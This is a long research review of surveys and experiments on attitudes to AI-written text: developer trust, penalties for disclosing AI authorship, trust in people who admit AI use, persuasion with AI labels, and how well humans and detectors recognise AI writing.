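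Developers can like AI tools without trusting them. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 46% of developers did not trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Experience seems to make developers warier, since The Decoder reports that a fifth of veterans *highly* distrusted the output. Professionals were still more positive about the tools than beginners (61% against 53%), perhaps because they are better at catching a model's mistakes.

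Stack Overflow reported that more than 87% of respondents to its 2026 survey had some trust in AI output, up from 31% in 2025, but it had changed the answer options between the two surveys. In 2026, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", a view that a careful programmer could have reported as distrust in 2025. Only 7% trusted AI for many tasks, including important decisions.

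Ardan Labs, a company that trains software engineers, reports that about 75% of programmers found AI useful for implementation (turning a design into working code). Only 35% found it useful for communication, and 46% neither used it for communication nor planned to. Ardan Labs suggests that programmers can run code to see whether it works but have no such test for a message. They may also worry about what a colleague would think of receiving an AI-written message. Programmers use AI constantly but do much of their own writing without it, which fits the idea that frequent users are selective about AI writing better than the idea that they are more relaxed about it in general.

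### Understanding AI and wanting to use it

People who use AI often don't necessarily understand it. Joan, the receptionist, uses a chatbot every working day but may not know how it produces a sentence. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found across several surveys and experiments that people with less understanding of AI, or lower AI literacy, were typically more receptive to it.

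In the study, people who knew less about AI were keener on it, but not because they thought it more capable or more ethical. They were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. Someone who knows how a language model builds a poem may find the result clever without feeling awe. The link between low AI literacy and high receptivity did not hold in the same way for tasks that do not seem especially human.

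This appears to contradict the Pew comparison, in which the most knowledgeable people were the most enthusiastic. But the AI experts had also made AI their career, and most expected to benefit from it. Few ordinary consumers earn a living from AI, so the effect of knowledge alone is easier to see among them. Receptivity also mainly means wanting to use AI. Someone could be delighted that a chatbot writes her a birthday poem and still refuse to buy a book of such poems.

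The surveys therefore support discernment better than acceptance when they ask about particular kinds of content. The evidence for acceptance comes mostly from comparing users with non-users, which doesn't show whether using AI changed anyone's mind.

### Who uses AI, and who answers

Suppose that 40 of 100 copy editors like the idea of AI and 60 dislike it. Thirty of those who like it and six of those who dislike it start using it, and nobody's opinion changes. A survey would then find that 83% of users like AI, compared with 16% of non-users. The gap would look like an effect of experience, but it would exist only because people who already liked AI were more likely to start using it.

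Among writers, opinions of AI clearly affect who uses it. Most of BookBub's non-users said they avoided AI because they thought it unethical. In companies and larger agencies, two-thirds of the writers in Bernoff's survey had decided for themselves to use AI. A fairer test of how familiarity affects opinion would compare them with the 14% whose managers required it, since those writers became familiar with AI regardless of their views. Rutgers found that daily users, many of whom needed AI for their jobs, were about as worried as other Americans, which hints at what such a test might show. The best test would give AI tools to a randomly chosen half of a group of writers and survey everyone again a year later.

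Income differences further complicate the comparison. Advanced users in Bernoff's survey had a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for non-users. Among freelancers and people in small agencies, 25% of advanced users but only 1% of non-users said AI had raised their income. A marketer who has gained clients and a copy editor who has lost two have good reasons to disagree about AI, however much either has used it. Part of the income gap probably predates AI, since the trades that use it most differ from those that use it least.

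None of these surveys of writers drew a random sample of the profession. Gotham Ghostwriters distributed its questionnaire through newsletters, marketing firms and writers' associations, and BookBub surveyed its own partners. If a marketers' association promotes a survey more than a copy editors' association does, the overall share of AI users among respondents goes up. People with strong feelings about AI are also more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. If enthusiastic users and angry non-users responded but indifferent writers didn't, the results would exaggerate the difference between users and non-users.

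The programmers are a self-selected group as well. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and that it reworded its question about AI use in 2026. Responses fell from more than 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. Many programmers now ask chatbots their simple questions and visit the site less, so the survey may be losing some of the heaviest AI users.

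Even when a survey repeats the same question, its results can mislead if the group of users is growing. The share of US adults who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in a year, according to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, and the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. This year's users therefore include many people who didn't use AI to write last year. If these new users are more sceptical than existing users, the average opinion of AI among users will fall even if nobody's opinion has changed.

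Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), the second edition of the survey, is meant to measure how attitudes have shifted since the first. The agency is recruiting through an open web link, with a prize draw for book vouchers, and plans to publish the results in early 2027. Unless it can match the answers of writers who took part both times, a change in the percentages could mean either that writers changed their minds or that different writers took part.

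## What happens when readers are told that AI was involved

In experiments with authorship labels, researchers decide at random which readers learn that AI was involved. This avoids the self-selection that complicates comparisons of AI users with non-users. In most of these experiments, readers like a story slightly less when they believe AI helped write it, and people who admit to using AI lose some of others' trust. Short arguments about public policy may be an exception. In the largest experiment on them covered here, they changed opinions about as much with an AI label as without one.

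### How to calculate the penalty

When two randomly chosen groups read the same text under different labels, the AI disclosure penalty is:

*penalty = average rating under the human label − average rating under the AI label*

Suppose eight people read the same story and rate it from 1 to 7. The four who think a person wrote it give it 6, 5, 5 and 4, an average of 5. The four who think AI wrote it give it 6, 5, 4 and 3, an average of 4.5. The penalty for the AI label is half a point, or 10% of the first group's average.

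To compare experiments that used different scales, researchers divide the penalty by the standard deviation of the ratings. The result is called Cohen's d. Here the standard deviation within the groups is about 1.1, so d is about 0.46.

Eight readers are far too few, however. If the person who gave the AI-labelled story a 3 had swapped groups with the person who gave the human-labelled story a 6, and both had kept their scores, the AI label would have appeared to raise ratings by one point. An experimenter needs roughly 270 readers for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

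### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and preregistered them all, recording their plans before collecting the data. In most of the experiments, people read a poem or a short piece of prose by ChatGPT and rated its quality, creativity or general appeal, or how much they enjoyed it. When readers were told that a person wrote the piece, the label usually credited a participant in an earlier study. They were therefore comparing AI with an anonymous amateur, so a famous author's prestige can't explain the lower ratings for writing labelled as AI.

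The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a statement from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research for publishers, gives a Cohen's d of 0.24 and reports a significant fall in 14 of the 16 experiments. The drop is about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. If you picked at random one reader who saw the AI label and one who didn't, the first would give the lower rating about 57% of the time, leaving ties aside, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

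The penalty can be this small even though large majorities object in opinion surveys, because those surveys count how many people object but barely measure how strongly.

Poor AI prose doesn't explain the penalty, because both groups read the same text. Readers might still forgive AI involvement in a very good story. Raj and colleagues tested this with five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, and compared the results with those for ChatGPT stories. In both experiments they added a third label saying that a person had written the story using an AI model.

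| Label | Average appeal, ChatGPT's stories | Average appeal, prize-winning stories |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 5.76 | 4.94 |
| Written by an AI model | 5.44 | 4.58 |
| Written by a person using an AI model | 5.32 | 4.64 |

The prize-winners lost about as much as ChatGPT's stories did. (The two columns come from separate experiments with different readers and subjects, so they are not a fair contest between ChatGPT and the prize-winners.)

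The third row is more surprising, because people in surveys object much less to AI assistance than to AI authorship, yet in these experiments the label for AI-assisted text lowered readers' opinion of a story about as much as the label for AI-generated text. One possible reason is that readers can't tell from "using an AI model" what the model did, and may assume the worst. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* similarly reports that people doubted labelled headlines, even when they were true or written by a human, because they assumed that AI had done everything. A label such as "AI checked the spelling" might have had a smaller effect, but Raj and colleagues did not test one.

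### Attempts to remove the penalty

Most of the 16 experiments were attempts to find conditions in which the penalty would shrink or disappear. "We really tried at different points to 'break' it", Raj told Dolan (2026) in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

Raj and colleagues first tested features of the text, reasoning that readers might mind AI less in writing that seems less human. They compared first-person with third-person stories, poems with prose, and sad or happy pieces with neutral ones. They also replaced the human characters with animals, aliens or robots. In one experiment, telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings of creativity and enjoyment less for stories about aliens. This was consistent with the theory, but the effect did not recur when they repeated the test with new stories.

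In the next experiment, half of the 3,590 participants were told to judge a story as art, and the other half to judge its objective quality and coherence. The penalty for disclosed AI involvement was about the same in both groups.

The researchers also tried changing what readers thought of AI. Some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, and others read about quantum computing. The articles about AI did not reduce the penalty. In other experiments, the researchers gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. This increased the penalty in the first test, perhaps because readers found the pretence off-putting, but made no significant difference in two further tests.

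The evidence that these changes fail is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because detecting a *change* in a small penalty takes many more participants than detecting the penalty. In one test of a humanised AI, with 1,280 participants, the penalty for an ordinary AI was about 0.44 points. The human details appeared to reduce it by 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so they could have removed nearly all of the penalty or made it somewhat worse. The comparison of artistic and objective judgement is more convincing because it had almost three times as many participants. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that any of these changes reliably removes the penalty, but one of them could still reduce it modestly.

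The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, whose members tend to be more comfortable with technology than the general public. The participants also read one short piece by a stranger. A reader who has followed a novelist for twenty years might react much more strongly to learning that AI wrote the latest book, or might forgive the novelist.

### Experiments that found no penalty

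In an earlier working paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, the same researchers (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) asked 1,383 Americans to rate short pieces by ChatGPT about the moon landing, the Mona Lisa or the disappearance of the aviator Amelia Earhart. Half of the pieces were factual and half were fiction. Readers who knew that ChatGPT had written them gave both kinds much the same ratings as readers who thought they were by "an author".

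Chance is unlikely to explain this result. With nearly 700 readers for each label, the experiment would have detected a penalty of 0.24 standard deviations about 99 times in 100. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, and some readers may have been impressed that a program could write a story at all. The topics may also have mattered, since people presumably read about the moon landing partly for the facts.

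The working paper's second experiment, on poems about regret, memory and impermanence, did find a penalty of between 0.14 and 0.18 standard deviations, mostly from poems in the first person. The researchers suggested that readers object when AI imitates a human experience it has not had, but their later experiments gave this idea little support. When they used narrative prose, the penalty appeared in both first-person and third-person stories and did not differ significantly between them.

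Raj and colleagues treated the prose experiment as a pilot and left it out of their 2026 average because it included non-fiction. They report that including it gives similar results, so leaving it out did not create the penalty.

One of the 16 experiments also tested whether people would pay to read more. The researchers offered 864 participants another piece of writing if they gave up a ten-cent bonus, and the AI label had no significant effect on how many accepted. This was the only measure of choice in the series that involved money, but it is weak evidence that people complain about AI and pay for it anyway. The same experiment found no significant penalty in the ratings for an AI without human details either, and with just over 200 readers in each condition, it had about a three in ten chance of missing a typical penalty. A decision about ten cents is also poor evidence about whether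 someone would spend $15 on a novel.

### Authenticity as an explanation

Raj and colleagues think readers mark down AI writing because it seems less authentic. To test this, they used mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the part of an effect that occurs through an intermediate factor from the rest.

The experiment with the prize-winning stories shows how the method works. The AI label lowered ratings of authenticity by 0.473 points. Among readers shown the same label, each extra point of authenticity went with an extra 0.681 points of appeal. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect through authenticity of −0.322. The total effect of the label on appeal was −0.393, which leaves a direct effect of −0.071, too small to distinguish from zero.

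Across the experiments that measured authenticity, *The authenticity penalty* reports a total effect of −0.327, of which −0.292 is through authenticity and −0.034 is direct (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Authenticity therefore accounts for about 89% of the penalty. The paper's supplement shows the same pattern in the final three experiments, with shares of 82% or more, so the split does not depend on one unusual result.

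But the split does not prove that authenticity causes the lower ratings. The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but could not do the same for how authentic each reader found a story. Someone who dislikes AI might give a labelled story low marks on every question, including the one about authenticity. Both sets of ratings would then fall even if neither affected the other.

Other explanations also fit the figures. In the same experiment, the label lowered readers' ratings of the author's cognitive abilities by 0.760 points, and each point on that rating was associated with 0.700 points of appeal. This gives an indirect effect of −0.532, which is larger than the whole penalty. In earlier experiments, the penalty could also be explained by how much effort readers thought the author had made. These factors are probably overlapping measures of a general feeling that a person put something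 of themselves into the story, since they can't each separately cause the whole penalty.

Raj and colleagues favor authenticity as the explanation because it accounted for the penalty in all eight experiments that measured it, and because its link with ratings remained when they controlled for the other explanations. A stronger test would change how authentic a story seems without mentioning AI. Researchers could tell some readers that a shipwreck story was written by a survivor, and tell others that the same story was written by a hired ghostwriter. If readers rated the story about a third of a point lower when it was credited to the ghostwriter, authenticity would look much more like a cause of the penalty.

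### Trust in people who disclose AI use

A reader can enjoy a text and still think less of the person who sent it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people lose trust in someone who discloses using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

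These percentages can't be compared directly with the much smaller 6.2% for creative writing, because the scales and situations differ too much. Several of the experiments also had little to do with writing. For example, a student may worry that a program will misjudge an essay, but that concern is about the grade, not the professor's writing. Trust also fell in the case closest to ordinary writing, in which a job applicant admitted using AI for a cover letter.

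Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked its output. The proofreading result is odd, because people readily accept AI proofreading in surveys. Perhaps saying that AI was used only for proofreading makes others wonder what else it did. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when people already knew about the AI use.

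The researchers explain the loss of trust in terms of legitimacy, meaning whether people regard a way of working as proper and in line with what others expect. In their view, admitting to AI use is like admitting to a shortcut. Honesty raises trust somewhat, but the shortcut lowers it more. If they are right, trust should recover as people come to see AI as a normal tool. In an article for the University of Arizona, they say it is still unclear whether this will happen.

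Staying silent is also risky, because trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust in a writer by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24. A writer who cared only about trust would then stay silent if the chance of exposure was below two in three, because the expected loss would be less than 16 points. Any penalty for disclosure creates this incentive, which may be one reason why only 26% of the authors in BookBub's survey who used AI told their readers.

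The incentive not to disclose AI use is probably strongest for personal messages. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that people responded less favorably to messages such as an emailed apology when told that AI was involved, but most people who were told nothing about the source did not suspect AI.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports an experiment in which readers' trust fell after they saw a detailed account of how AI had contributed to a news article, but not after they saw a one-line notice. Readers checked the sources more often after either notice. With only 40 participants, the experiment was too small to show that short notices are harmless.

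### Why labels did not weaken policy arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. A language model wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one group that the author was an "expert AI model", told another that it was a human policy expert, and showed a third no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

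The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. But support rose only 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance, and 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

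The experiment can't rule out a small penalty, because its margin of error includes a loss of up to 2.89 points relative to the human expert, or about 30% of the average change in opinion. Among people who believed their labels, the estimated loss was 1.82 points, which came close to statistical significance. Even so, 2.89 points is only about 0.18 standard deviations, judging from the spread of the changes in opinion, so a penalty as large as the average of 0.24 for creative writing looks unlikely.

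One reason for the contrast may be that an argument can be convincing whoever wrote it. If importing medicines from Canada would make them cheaper, that is still true when the argument is AI-generated, whereas a poem about regret loses more of its effect if nobody felt the regret. Gallegos and colleagues similarly note that their own messages relied on evidence, and they expect that labels could weaken personal appeals more.

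The label also described the model flatteringly, as an expert trained in US policy, whereas the fiction experiments mentioned only ChatGPT or "an advanced AI model". A plain "AI-generated" notice might have made the messages less persuasive. The researchers also chose policies that few people had strong views about, to give the messages a good chance of working.

A third possibility is that ratings and tests of persuasion measure different things. A reader can give an AI story a low score in protest without losing anything, but few people would turn against student athletes just to protest against AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier research, describes one study in which people rated an adviser as less competent when they knew it was AI, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. In another, people judged arguments to be less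 persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. Neither result shows that the label would have stopped an argument from changing anyone's mind. But protest can't be the whole explanation, because people in the policy experiment could have protested by calling the message inaccurate but didn't.

Other experiments have found that labels reduce persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. The same review reports that conversations with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human. Results for health may differ from those for the four policies because readers have to take more of the health claims on trust.

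In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in what a post's AI-generated image implied. A photograph persuades largely because a camera recorded something that happened, and an AI label removes that reason to believe it. The origin of a written argument matters less when readers can check its evidence.

### Which readers penalise AI most

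Labels also make readers disagree more with one another. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, collected 407 short essays and stories. Some writers worked alone, some used ChatGPT to polish their own drafts, and others asked ChatGPT for a draft and then directed the revisions. Another 786 people rated the pieces from one to five stars, with or without a description of ChatGPT's role.

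Readers gave AI-drafted essays and stories lower ratings when they were told that AI was involved. Being told that ChatGPT had only polished the text lowered the ratings of stories but not of essays. In several of these cases, ratings of the same piece also varied more, which suggests that some readers cared a good deal and others hardly at all. Disclosure could have serious consequences in a competition, since it significantly reduced the share of AI-drafted work among the top-rated essays, though not among the top-rated stories.

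Confident writers appeared to be harsher, though the evidence is thin. People with above-average confidence in their own writing took 0.32 stars off AI-drafted essays, 0.26 off AI-drafted stories and 0.18 off AI-polished stories. Less confident writers significantly lowered their ratings only for AI-drafted essays, by 0.23 stars. People who take pride in their writing may resent those who skip the work. However, the margins of error for the two essay estimates overlap almost completely.

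Familiarity with ChatGPT seemed to matter more. People who knew it less well took 0.39 stars off AI-drafted essays and 0.28 off AI-drafted stories, while those who knew it well made no significant deduction for either. But those who knew it well took 0.26 stars off stories that ChatGPT had only polished, perhaps because they knew from experience that ChatGPT can largely rewrite a story when asked to polish it. The result could also be due to chance, because Li and colleagues made 24 estimates (two kinds of reader on each of two traits, for two kinds of text and three ways of writing), and about one in twenty would appear significant even if labels had no effect.

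That experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and familiarity with AI mattered less in later research. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. When Schilke and Reimann combined their experiments, trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it still fell. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference between people who were familiar with AI tools and people who weren't.

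For *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues asked 261 people in Japan to read texts ranging from an encyclopedia entry to a letter for a friend in hospital, and to rate the author. They then told the readers that AI had generated or edited between 0% and 100% of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. In fact, AI had written every text, with minor human corrections, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random.

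As the stated share of AI rose, readers trusted the author less and rated them as less competent, less likeable and less concerned for others. People who rated their own AI skills more highly lowered their scores less. The skill that mattered depended on the rating. For example, the ability to recognise AI went with a smaller loss of trust, and the ability to use AI went with a smaller loss of perceived competence. This supports the idea that familiarity reduces the penalty. It also fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that frequent users still apply the penalty, because familiarity can reduce it without removing it.

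The Japanese result also seems to conflict with the finding by Tully, Longoni and Appel that people who understand AI less are more receptive to it. The difference may come from the questions asked. The Japanese participants reported how well they could use AI, recognise it and resist its influence, and people can feel confident about these abilities without knowing how a language model works.

The experiment's design probably exaggerates the penalty. Participants learned about the AI only after forming an impression of the author, so some may have felt deceived. That resembles exposure, which Schilke and Reimann found damages trust more than voluntary disclosure does. Participants also answered the same questions before and after learning about the AI, so they could easily have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to change.

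The readers' comments show how much a label can influence what people think they see in a text. In 132 of 929 comments, readers complained about a mechanical or unnatural style. Some may have been right about the text as a whole, since AI had written all of it. But they had seen the same sentences a few minutes earlier, and the highlighted ones could have been the worst only by chance.

The kind of text mattered as well as the kind of reader. Trust, likeability and perceived concern for others fell most for letters to friends and other personal messages. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology because AI had supposedly contributed 10% of it. The same percentage in an instruction manual might not bother almost any reader, AI-literate or not.

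In the policy experiment, Gallegos and colleagues found that the AI label's effect varied with age. Among older people, it reduced persuasion by about three points compared with the human label. Pew Research Center's question about paintings showed the opposite age pattern, with younger adults much harsher. Raj and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on ratings of creative writing, so neither result reliably indicates how older and younger readers react to a labelled story.

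Self-rated confidence is also a poor measure of expertise. Li and colleagues recruited their confident writers from the same paid online panel as everyone else, so some may have been confident but not skilled. To find out whether novelists and editors penalise AI more than other readers do, researchers would need to give both groups the same labelled stories.

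## Who notices AI text without being told

Readers can penalise AI writing only if they know or suspect that AI wrote it. When researchers ask people to tell AI-generated text from human writing, most do little better than chance, although a few people who often write with language models are very good at it. Hardly anyone seems to suspect AI in an ordinary message unless asked, and frequent AI users are no more suspicious than anyone else.

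### When researchers ask

Two rates measure how well a reader recognises AI text. The **true positive rate** is the share of AI texts that the reader calls AI, and the **false positive rate** is the share of human texts that the reader calls AI. Tossing a coin for each text would give about 50% on both.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, measured both rates with 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, so the subjects matched. Participants read the articles in batches of 60, with 30 human-written and 30 AI-generated articles in random order. They judged whether each article was human-written or AI-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph.

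Nine people judged the first batch, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four of them did not use language models for writing, and five often used them for it. The table gives the average result per person.

| | Did not write with AI | Often wrote with AI |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| AI articles caught, out of 30 | 17 | 28 |
| False positive rate | about 52% | 3.3% |
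| Human articles wrongly flagged, out of 30 | about 16 | 1 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 60 | about 31 | about 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

People who did not write with AI identified only about one more article correctly than expected from random guessing, but they were nearly as confident as the frequent users. The frequent users did even better as a group. Across all five batches, their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, an AI-generated article that they mistook for human writing.

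Five people is a very small sample, and Russell and colleagues chose them for their skill. One came from the pilot study. To find the others, the researchers recruited ten people with a background in editing or writing who often used language models, and tested them on five difficult articles. Those who got at least four right went on to the full batch, where they needed 54 correct verdicts out of 60. Four of the ten qualified. The 92.7% therefore partly reflects how the group was selected, since anyone who did badly on that batch was excluded.

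The four later batches are a fairer test because the group was already fixed. In those, the average frequent user caught 85.5% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones. One copy editor accounts for much of the drop. This person caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles in the first batch but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model that often used contractions and slang, which the copy editor took as signs of a human author. When the researchers instructed o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the copy editor caught none. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other four relied on different clues.

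Most of the frequent users were editors, writers or proofreaders, so they were writing specialists as well as AI users. But three of the four people who did badly also worked with words, including an author and copywriter who had never used a language model. The fourth used chatbots every day, though not for writing. With so few people, the evidence is little more than anecdotal, but it suggests that neither writing for a living nor using a chatbot every day is enough to recognize AI text. This agrees with a Villanova finding that expertise in AI, not in literature, predicted correct guesses.

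### The cues readers use

The people who did not write with AI often relied on the wrong signs. They took fancy or unusual words as a sign of AI, tended to attribute anything in a neutral tone to it, and expected human authors to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, when humans actually made more. Professional journalists use a neutral tone and the occasional unusual word, which helps explain why these readers mistook half of the human articles for AI text.

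The frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, often because a model kept listing things in threes, and grammar in 25%, often because it was too perfect. They discussed originality in 24%, and found it lacking in the AI articles. One of them looked for quotations in which every expert spoke in the same voice. Another noticed recurring names. Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

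These cues are more reliable than a hunch about fancy words, but they can still mislead. Human journalists sometimes write "delve" or "crucial", and vocabulary came up in 31% of the explanations frequent users gave when they mistook a human article for AI. Cues also differ between models. One frequent user who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in the same batch. o1-pro's articles tended to use the names of real people, so looking for the name Emily would not have helped identify them.

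The traits that make people suspect AI also depend on where they find the text. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 high school students and undergraduates in Vermont and compared their answers with the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for flagging suspected AI text. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Enthusiasm stands out in an encyclopedia because it is supposed to be neutral, whereas people expect some feeling in a personal piece. People often seem to suspect AI when the tone is wrong for the setting. Morgenstern and colleagues did not check whether the suspicions were correct, and human authors can get the tone wrong too.

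### Tests published in 2026

Studies of human readers lag behind the models. For *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news, Loth, Kappes and Pahl built a website, JudgeGPT, where 1,054 people rated short texts on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Texts from all six language models received average ratings near the middle of the scale, not significantly different from those for human texts. But the newest model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the study doesn't show how well readers would judge text from the much better models of late 2026.

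It isn't strong evidence about the older models either, because a machine wrote about 98% of the texts. If participants rated all the texts equally often, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing. With so few, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were at least 0.4 standard deviations. The published figures are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each rated at least five texts would have made more than 5,000 judgements, not 2,318.

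The conclusion is still plausible because better-balanced experiments support it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI. They were right only 50% to 52% of the time.

In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 58.6% of fake AI-generated news stories as machine-made, but only 44.6% of truthful ones. They may have treated signs that a story was false as signs that a machine wrote it, which would make accurate AI text less likely to arouse suspicion.

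Readers of scientific abstracts in *LLM or Human?* (2026) could label each one "human", "human-written but edited by a language model" or "AI-generated". In 33 judgements of wholly AI-generated abstracts, they chose "human" 20 times, the mixed option ten times and "AI-generated" three times. They were evidently willing to believe that AI had helped with an abstract, but rarely that it had written all of it. One reader also blamed a language model for "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in an abstract that a person had written. The weaker readers made the same mistake with the news articles.

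Software has improved at spotting AI text far more clearly than people have. An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and general-purpose language models can now do the same job. In tests by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One member of the team works for the company that sells Pangram, but the Gemini results hardly help that company.

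Text that a person wrote and AI then rewrote or polished is harder to recognise. In a smaller sample, the leading models detected AI's role in the wording of 77% to 81% of such texts. Some texts in the sample had barely changed, because the researchers counted any text that had passed through a model, however light the edit.

### When nobody asks

A detection test tells readers that some of the texts are by AI, which they don't know in ordinary life. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, describes two experiments by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar that avoided this problem. The experiments had 647 and 654 participants, all adults in the United States.

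In the first experiment, in November 2024, participants imagined receiving an email from Alex, who was a friend saying thank you, a colleague commenting on a project, or a stranger applying for work as a nanny or data analyst. ChatGPT had written all four emails. Zhu and Molnar randomly varied what participants learned about the source, then asked them to rate Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. The scores below are roughly in standard deviations above or below the average.

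| What participants learned about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | +0.39 |
| It could be by Alex or by a chatbot | +0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The penalty for the chatbot's email, compared with one Alex wrote, was a Cohen's d of 1.69, about seven times the average penalty for creative writing. One likely reason is that participants rated the sender, not the text. They also learned that Alex had done none of the writing, which probably reflects worse on a sender than most other uses of AI.

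People who were told nothing about the source liked Alex as much as people who believed Alex had written every word. If many of them had suspected a chatbot and marked Alex down as heavily as those who knew, their average would have been lower. Given the margin of error, at most about 6% of them could have done so.

Even when participants read that either a person or AI could have written the email, their ratings fell only about a fifth of the way from the human score to the AI score, as if they thought there was a 19% chance that AI had written it. Yet 46% of the sample had used AI to write or edit a message to somebody within the previous two weeks.

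Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later to see whether people had become warier. They used new messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, a social media post about an internship and a dating profile, and found the same pattern. Participants who were told nothing about the source also assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer.

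According to Molnar's summary for the University of Michigan, people who used AI at least every other day trusted the sender as readily as non-users did when they knew nothing about a message's source. This surprised Molnar, who had expected experience to make people more sceptical. Frequent users judged openly AI-written messages slightly less harshly than non-users did.

Both experiments used imaginary senders, and participants had nothing to lose by trusting Alex. Amazon reviews provide some evidence about real readers who raise the subject themselves. In February and March 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books. A language model that scored the reviews flagged 38 of them (4.4%) as alleging that AI had written the book, but two of those did not mention AI. The sample consists of prominent complaints by dissatisfied customers, so the figure is not the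 share of all readers who suspect AI.

The accusations appeared in 35% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI, compared with less than 6% in every other category. Those books may contain more AI text. Their subject may also remind readers that AI authorship is possible, as the hint about Alex's email did.

Reviewers' evidence ranged from solid to non-existent. Some readers of gardening books complained that the author did not exist or that the photographs showed the wrong plants, problems anyone can notice without judging the prose. Seven of the 36 genuine accusations came with no evidence. Two concerned books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so at least those two were wrong. "AI-generated" seems to have become a general insult for writing that people find repetitive or dull. Some of the Vermont students likewise understood "this feels very chatgpt" as a put-down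 rather than a claim about authorship.

Among people who look for AI text without being asked, a few may do most of the flagging. Wikipedia editors placed 11,882 warnings about suspected AI text between October 2024 and September 2026. Three of the 797 editors involved placed about 70% of them.

### Why skilled readers can miss AI in daily life

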